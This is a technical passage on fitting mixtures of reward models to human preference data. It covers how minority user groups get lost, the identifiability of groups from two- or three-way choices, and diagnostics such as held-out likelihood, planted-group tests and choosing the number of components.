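Training uses gradient EM, which replaces the exact refit with a single gradient step. By the theorem, training brings the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions below a chosen level with high probability, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The theorem assumes unlimited data, centres that are far apart, components that start at randomly drawn inputs, and linear functions that start from a least-squares fit to nearby data. For groups of similar size, the number of components must be at least on the order of $m \log m$.

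The logarithm comes from the random starting points. At least one component must start in each group, because components cannot cross wide gaps later, as in Jin and colleagues' theorem. It takes about $m \log m$ random draws to hit all $m$ groups, so with that many components, every group will probably have at least one at the start.

The requirement is harder to meet when a group is small, because the number of components needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. In a large population with a 10% minority, 29 random starting users give a 95% chance of including at least one minority user. A 1% minority requires 299. The 29 starting users are about as many as a two-component fit drew in total over the 15 restarts it needed in the previous section. Spare components therefore do the same search in one run, but all of them have to be trained together.

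In simulations with 2 to 50 groups, success changed sharply along the $m \log m$ curve, and fits with exactly as many components as groups often failed. The least-squares start was unnecessary in practice, since components with random linear functions succeeded almost as often as long as the starting centres covered the groups.

#### What a balancing penalty did

Candocia and colleagues next fitted 16 components to 10,000 data points from six groups. The groups were equally large in one condition and had skewed shares in the other, where the effective number of groups was 3.79. They added the KL penalty with coefficients from 0 to 1 and ran every setting 20 times. A run succeeded if the divergence between the true and fitted distributions was at most 0.02 at the last three checkpoints.

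| Penalty coefficient | Success, equal groups | Success, skewed groups | Effective number, equal groups | Effective number, skewed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 6.09 | 3.82 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 85% | about 7.0 | about 5.4 |
| 0.4 or more | 25–45% | 25–45% | higher still | higher still |

Without a penalty, the effective number of components almost exactly matched the effective number of groups. A mild penalty spread use across surplus components without affecting success, and a stronger one made most runs fail. The penalty favours equal use of the 16 components, not of the six groups, so it can cause failure even when the groups are equal, which is the more surprising case. For example, random starts might place 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 components in the six groups. A perfect fit would then have a penalty of at least 0.18, or 0.07 after multiplying by a coefficient of 0.4. This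 exceeds the success threshold of 0.02, so training may reduce the total loss by accepting a worse fit.

In the skewed condition, the smallest group has a true share of one in a million, so it is expected to supply only 0.01 data points out of 10,000. In practice there are five groups, with shares between 7% and 39%, so the condition doesn't test rare groups.

Candocia and colleagues use only synthetic data, generated by the same kind of model they fit. The position of each input to the gate also reveals its group, whereas users with different tastes may answer exactly the same questions. A mixture over users would have to identify a person's group from their labels instead. In the penalty experiment, the centres are 8 standard deviations apart, so each data point provides an average of 32 nats of evidence about its group. A user in the running example has two contested comparisons and would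 need about 38 to provide as much evidence.

Spare reward models also need enough users to train on. Sixteen components for 30 users would average fewer than two users each, and components trained on so few users overfit. The approach suits a large population in which each person has answered many contested comparisons.

### Deleting the surplus

Candocia and colleagues pruned the trained models by keeping the $k$ components with the largest mixing weights and rescaling those weights to sum to one, without retraining. Models trained without a penalty needed only about six of their 16 components to match their best predictive performance. Strongly balanced models needed nearly all of them, because every group's data was spread over several components.

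Pruning by weight could delete a minority's reward model if the majority has several copies. Suppose a fit to the running example has six components, and five are copies that split the majority equally. Each copy has a weight of 0.18 and the minority's component has 0.10, so keeping the two largest leaves two models of the majority and none of the minority. In Candocia and colleagues' experiments, free weights concentrated on one component per group. But exact copies can keep any split of their combined weight, and the Dirichlet results showed that some priors favour such copies. A developer should therefore merge components with nearly the same reward gaps before deleting any.

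The overall fit is also a poor guide to which components are safe to delete. Removing the minority's component from the correct two-component fit, without retraining, lowers the expected log-likelihood by only 1.0 nat over all 600 labels. A developer who looked only at that figure could easily delete the only model that prefers B.

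## Telling collapse, a single shared preference and a distorted fit apart

When one component dominates a fit, the model may have lost a minority group, or the population may share a single preference. Several well-used components may describe real groups, or a stabiliser may have produced them. How well a developer can tell these cases apart depends mostly on how many contested comparisons each user has labelled.

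### How many labels it takes to place a user

Suppose every parameter in the running example is correct. On a contested comparison, a label of B adds 1.39 nats of evidence for the minority component, and a label of A subtracts the same amount. Minority users pick B 80% of the time, so each of their contested labels adds 0.83 nats on average. The mixing weights put the minority component at a 2.20-nat disadvantage, which the average evidence first exceeds at the third contested label.

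Individual users vary around that average. Hard assignment puts a user in the minority component only if they have given at least two more Bs than As.

| Contested labels per user | Minority users placed correctly | Majority users misplaced, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.7 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.2 |

The third label lowers the share of minority users placed correctly, because all three answers now have to be B. It also prevents most misplacements of majority users. Three labels are enough to place the average minority user correctly, but placing nine in ten minority users correctly takes six.

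### Estimating a group's size without finding its members

With one contested label per user, hard assignment leaves the minority component empty even though every parameter is correct. Soft assignment keeps the minority group at its true size of 3 users. On average, 7.8 users answer B and each has a responsibility of 0.31 for the minority component, while 22.2 answer A and each has 0.03, so the responsibilities sum to 3.

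This holds for any number of labels. If $P(y)$ is the probability of a set of answers $y$ in the whole population, and $P_2(y)$ its probability in the minority, the average responsibility is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\frac{w_2 P_2(y)}{P(y)} = w_2.$$

Soft assignment therefore preserves a correct weight, but the data must also be able to rule out incorrect ones. With $m$ contested comparisons, there are $2^m - 1$ independent frequencies for the possible combinations of answers. Two groups have $2m + 1$ unknowns, which are one weight and, for each comparison, two probabilities. One comparison gives 1 frequency for 3 unknowns, two give 3 for 5, and three give 7 for 7. With three, the solution is unique apart from the names of the groups, provided that the groups differ on all three comparisons. The common comparisons don't help, because both groups answer them alike.

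The three-comparison case shows how a group's size can be estimated without placing any user. Count A as 1 and B as 0, and subtract the average of 0.74 from every answer. The product of a user's answers to two contested comparisons then averages $w(1-w)\delta^2 = 0.0324$, where $w$ is the minority's share and $\delta = 0.6$ is the difference between the groups' probabilities. The product of three answers averages $-w(1-w)(1-2w)\delta^3 = -0.0156$. Dividing the size of the second average by the first raised to the power 1.5 cancels $\delta$ and leaves

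$$\frac{1-2w}{\sqrt{w(1-w)}} = 2.67,$$

which gives $w = 0.1$.

The estimate needs many users. With 30 users, the standard error of the three-way average is about 0.021, which is larger than the average itself. With 3,000 users, the standard error falls to 0.002.

### One comparison from each user

Chidambaram and colleagues consider infinitely many users who each label one comparison. They assume a user's reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features and the vector $\beta$ gives the user's weight on each feature. The distribution of $\beta$ over the population is identifiable if no other distribution produces the same choice probabilities for every set of features.

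The distribution of users' tastes is not identifiable from two-way choices, as a counterexample shows. Half the users have tastes $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. If the first half prefers one response with probability $\sigma(t)$, the second half prefers it with probability $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, so the average is one half for every pair of responses and every $\beta$. Two groups with strong opposite tastes therefore look the same as a population that has no preference.

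The same cancellation affects unequal groups. On the contested comparisons of the running example, a 9:1 split gives A a probability of 0.74. The probability is also 0.74 if 80% of users share the majority's taste and 20% answer at random. Single labels cannot show whether the dissenting answers come from a minority with its own preferences or from careless users.

The counterexample depends on each user giving only one label. If two equal camps pick A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a user gives the same letter on two contested comparisons 68% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent users. Chidambaram and colleagues also write that a finite number of binary labels per user is not enough in general, which is a stronger claim than their lemma. They prove that a user's own $\beta$ can be recovered from many binary labels if the compared responses differ in enough directions, but they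 consider this unrealistic for large reward models because the number of labels required grows with the number of features. A mixture with a few groups needs fewer labels because it only has to tell the groups apart, not estimate each user's tastes.

Limiting the number of groups can help even with single labels, if the same responses appear in several comparisons. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers two user types who compare pairs from a shared set of items. Five items give ten pair probabilities for nine unknowns, which is enough equations for a unique solution to be possible. The paper calls such a mixture generically identifiable if the parameters without a unique solution have measure zero, meaning that randomly drawn parameters would almost never be among them. One exception is a mixture of two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite preferences.

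*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* cites limits on the number of identifiable components in mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, which extend Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two items. With eight items, mixtures of up to six components are generically identifiable, but there are some exceptions with five or more components.

### Three options instead of two

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each user to pick the best of three responses. They rely on a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, which says that the distribution of $\beta$ is identifiable from one such choice per user under four conditions:

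- Each choice has at least three options.
- A user's tastes are independent of the features of the options shown to them.
- The features can take all values in some region around zero, so the options vary at least slightly in every direction.
- The moments of the distribution (the averages of the powers of $\|\beta\|$) are finite and do not grow too fast. If $m_l$ is the average of $\|\beta\|^l$, the sum of $m_l^{-1/l}$ over all $l$ must be infinite.

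The proof recovers the moments from the way choice probabilities change near zero features, and the last condition guarantees that the moments determine the distribution. With two options, some moments cannot be recovered this way. For example, the average squared strength of users' tastes does not affect how the probabilities change at $t = 0$, because the curve $\sigma(t)$ has no curvature there. With three options, two of them equally good, the probability of choosing the third is $\sigma(t - \log 2)$. This curve is not symmetric about $t = 0$, so opposite tastes no longer cancel. If half the users rate an option 1.39 above two equal alternatives and half rate it 1.39 below, the first group chooses it 67% of the time and the second 11%. The average is 39%, compared with 33% for indifferent users.

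A finite set of text responses satisfies the third condition only approximately. The theorem also concerns the distribution over an infinite population, so it does not imply that one three-way choice is enough to assign a particular user to a cluster.

To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, each user choosing once between short self-descriptions. Two of the personalities had exactly opposite tastes, and each made up 30% of users. The table shows the accuracy for each personality, and the last column gives their average, weighted by population share.

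| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| one model per true personality | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

With two options, the mixture did no better on average than a single model, as the lemma suggests. With three options, it did better for both opposed personalities but remained far below models trained with the true group labels. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so identifiability may not explain the whole gain.

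### Sizes, predictions and held-out likelihood

The checks that need the least compute use a single trained model. The next table shows three of them applied to possible fits of the running example. The last two columns give the expected gain in log-likelihood over a single pooled model, in nats per held-out user (a user whose labels were not used in training), if each held-out user labels two or ten contested comparisons of the same kind.

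| Fit | Weights | Effective number | Probability of A in each component | Gain, 2 labels | Gain, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.43 |
| one component empty | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.74, none | 0 | 0 |
| duplicates | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| leak of 0.05, groups known | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.80, 0.39 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| equal sizes, groups known | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.80, 0.68 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
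| Dirichlet smoothing, final fit | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.92, 0.56 | 0.013 | 0.08 |

#### Component sizes

The effective number can be low for a correct fit and high for a fit with duplicate components. In the table, the three fits with the highest effective number all lack a component that prefers B.

Component sizes are least informative when training controls them. For example, Shen and colleagues add a penalty to MiCRo that favours equal weights on every prompt. With ten components, the penalty is 1.15 nats higher per comparison when one component has all the weight than when the weights are equal. An untrained model's preference loss is only 0.69 nats, so roughly equal weights in MiCRo would be weak evidence of distinct groups.

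#### Differences between predictions

Comparing the components' predictions exposes duplicates, but a high correlation can also make distinct components look like duplicates. In the correct fit of the running example, the two components' reward gaps have a correlation of 0.92 over the 20 comparisons if the order of the options is random, because the components agree on the 18 common ones. Shen and colleagues suggest merging components whose held-out predictions are highly correlated. With a threshold of 0.9, that rule would delete the minority's model here. The rule is safer for their own training data because they removed the pairs on which all rating dimensions agreed.

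Listing the comparisons on which the components prefer different options is more informative. The correct fit has two such comparisons, and the last two fits in the table have none. If the components instead differ a little on many common comparisons, they have probably separated careful users from careless ones, or fitted noise.

Shen and colleagues evaluated ten components on nine qualities, such as clarity and humour. The fourth and tenth are likely duplicates, because their accuracies differ by at most 7.5 points on any quality. Components with equal accuracy can still make different predictions, so confirming the duplication would require comparing their predictions directly.

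#### Held-out likelihood

A mixture that has found real groups should predict new users' labels better than a pooled model. The score has to cover all of a user's labels jointly, as the training likelihood does.

With two contested labels per user, the test is weak. The correct model's gain of 0.013 nats is small compared with its variation between users, so the gain needs about 600 held-out users to reach two standard errors. With ten contested labels per user, about 55 users are enough.

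The final fit under Dirichlet smoothing passes the two-label test as well as the correct model, because both predict the same frequencies of answers. Ten labels per user clearly separate the two (0.08 against 0.43 nats). A developer who can't collect ten contested labels from every user could collect them from a small validation panel, as long as it is large enough to include some minority users.

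### Agreement between repeated runs

Training from several random starting points shows whether the assignments depend on the start. Components have no fixed order, so a comparison of two runs has to ignore their names. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}.$$

Here $R$ is the share of user pairs that both runs put in the same component or both runs separate, and $E$ is the value of $R$ expected by chance, given the component sizes. The index is 1 for identical assignments and about 0 for unrelated ones.

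The correction for chance matters when one group dominates. A collapsed fit that puts all 30 users together agrees with the true 27-to-3 split on 354 of the 435 pairs, or 81%, but its adjusted index is 0.

If the index is low, the component each person is assigned to depends on the starting point, so the components are a poor basis for conclusions about groups. A high index shows only that training is repeatable, since every run may collapse in the same way or a stabiliser may push every run towards the same distorted fit.

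A stricter version fits the two runs to separate halves of each user's labels. In the running example, a split based on accidental answers to common comparisons would then have an expected index of 0, because accidents in one half don't predict accidents in the other. Real groups should reappear, but less clearly when each user has few labels. With correct parameters and a large population, the index is only 0.31 with two contested labels in each half, and 0.88 with ten. A low index is therefore weak evidence against groups when labels are few. A positive index isn't conclusive either, since some annotators are consistently careless and would also be grouped together in both halves.

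### Planted groups

The tests so far cannot show that a minority is absent. To show that, a developer needs to know whether the training procedure would have found one. The most direct way to find out is to keep the real users, comparisons and label counts but replace the answers with simulated ones. In the simulation, most users answer according to the pooled model, while a planted group of, say, 10% has different preferences on some comparisons. The developer then runs the full procedure, including the stabiliser, many times.

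If the fitting procedure usually recovers a minority group planted in simulated data but finds none in the real data, a minority of that size and distinctness is unlikely. If it misses the planted group, a dominant component in the real fit doesn't indicate whether the population shares one preference. A control simulation without a planted group is also needed to measure how often the procedure finds a second component when none exists. The result applies only to groups like the planted one, so the simulations should vary the group's size and how far its preferences differ from the majority's.

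*TRAIL-IRL* (2026), which covers clustering recorded behaviour by the reward it pursues, uses a test on data built with a known number of reward classes. It finds the best match between fitted and true components, then measures the error in their rewards. It also computes the mixture's likelihood on new recordings. Both measures can be applied to mixtures of reward models. The reward error for a small group should be reported separately, because an average over components or users can be low even when that group's model is wrong.

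Most published tests on preference data have used large planted groups. The smallest group in Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments is 15% of users, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested their mixture on two groups of equal size.

### Changing the stabiliser

Varying a stabiliser's strength reveals its effect. The table shows how the minority component in the running example changes with the leak when every user is in the correct group.

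| Leak | Learned probability of A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | −0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The gap changes steadily with the leak, so the leak setting is shaping the reward function. Extending a straight line through the gaps at the two smallest leaks gives −1.31 at zero leak, close to the true −1.39. If the gap had stayed nearly constant over a wide range of leaks, the data would be determining it.

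Lowering the stabiliser's strength can also make a component suddenly empty or turn into a duplicate. This shows that the stabiliser was keeping the component in use, but not whether the component described a real group. The planted test shows whether a real group of that size would also disappear at the lower setting. If the population shares one preference, changing the leak should barely change the predictions, because every component learns from people with the same tastes.

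Another test is to switch the stabiliser off and continue training. If the component keeps its users and its predictions move away from the majority's, the data support the component. For example, if a leaky fit assigned users correctly, one refit without the leak restores the probability of 0.2.

The fit may still be distorted even if nothing changes. The final fit under Dirichlet smoothing matches the expected answers to two contested comparisons, so soft EM without smoothing leaves it unchanged. Suppose every user labels a third contested comparison, for which the components make the same predictions. The fit no longer matches the expected answers, and training starts to move away from it. But after two rounds the weight has changed by less than 0.003, so a developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the fit was stable.

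### Choosing the number of components

Raising $K$ reduces the error from grouping different people together but increases the error from having less data per component. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) derives the same trade-off for a method that sets a similarity threshold instead of fixing $K$, where a looser threshold reduces noise but adds bias.

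*The Sign Estimator* compares several values of $K$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias simulated the preferences of 200 personas based on survey respondents, drew 4,000 users from these personas with five labels each, and fitted mixtures by hard assignment without mixing weights. They measured how well the average of the components' reward functions matched the population's true average. Two components did better than one pooled model, but three and five did worse than two. The sign estimator, a single model trained with a different loss and no information about who gave which label, did better than all of them.

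Aouad and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline: noise from dividing the users, and convergence to poor fits. Noise is plausible because each component has 2,880 coefficients and, with five equal components, only about 4,000 labels to fit them. Convergence to poor fits is also plausible, since all components start at random points around the pooled fit and may separate slowly or along accidental differences.

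The comparison does not show that the population has two groups. Its 200 personas all have different preferences, and the score concerns only their average. The average is also defined inconsistently, since the text weights each component by its number of users and the pseudocode weights all components equally. In the running example, that choice changes the average gap on a contested comparison from 1.11 to 0.

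Shen and colleagues found that extra components did little harm. On the data with nine qualities, accuracy was lower with one or five components and levelled off as $K$ grew further. But they scored each quality by whichever component predicted it best, so a surplus component could hardly lower the score. Extra components did make their second stage harder, because the network that chooses between components needed more labelled examples.

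Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of clusters, $K$, using a validation set with many labels from a few diverse users. They picked four for both datasets, although one had only three planted personalities. Their criterion was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Overconfidence can inflate this margin. For Pakistani users in their polling data, EM-DPO had a larger margin than a model trained on the true group (1.62 against 1.18) but lower accuracy (76.7% against 77.9%). Held-out likelihood is safer because it penalises confident mistakes.

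Criteria that penalise extra parameters can miss a real minority when users give few contested labels. The Bayesian information criterion favours another component only if the log-likelihood rises by more than $\frac{1}{2}\log N$ per added parameter. In the running example, a second component adds 20 reward gaps and a weight, and the true improvement exceeds the penalty only with about 7,000 users. If each user gave ten contested labels, about 180 users would be enough. So when the criterion selects one component for 30 users, they may share a preference or include an undetected minority.

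Sometimes practical limits determine $K$. Kim and colleagues let whoever deploys a robot choose it, because each additional control policy may need its own safety validation. The components are then the best available division into $K$ parts, and their number isn't evidence of how many groups exist.

### What average accuracy leaves out

In the running example, losing the minority's model lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the minority is 10% of users, 10% of the labels are contested, and accuracy on the minority's contested labels falls from 80% to 20%. For a group of 1%, the drop would be 0.06 points.

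Even a correct mixture may not improve accuracy when it has to infer a new user's group. After the user chooses B on one contested comparison, the mixture lowers the probability of A on the other from 0.74 to 0.62. Its best guess is still A, the same as the pooled model's. The improved probability shows up in the likelihood but not in accuracy, which depends only on whether the guess is right.

In both real and simulated results, average accuracy can hide large differences between qualities or groups of users. A single reward model averaged 66% accuracy across Shen and colleagues' nine qualities, but scored 88% on humour and 33% on scientific rigour. In Chidambaram and colleagues' polling data, EM-DPO raised accuracy for British users, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%, and lowered it for Indonesian users from 73.2% to 71.5%. The population-weighted average rose by only 0.3 points.

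Developers rarely know the groups in real data, so they can't always compute such figures. They can still report accuracy on contested comparisons separately, and measure it by group for planted users or a validation panel. Grouping users by the fitted components is a poor substitute, because a collapsed mixture puts minority users in with everyone else.
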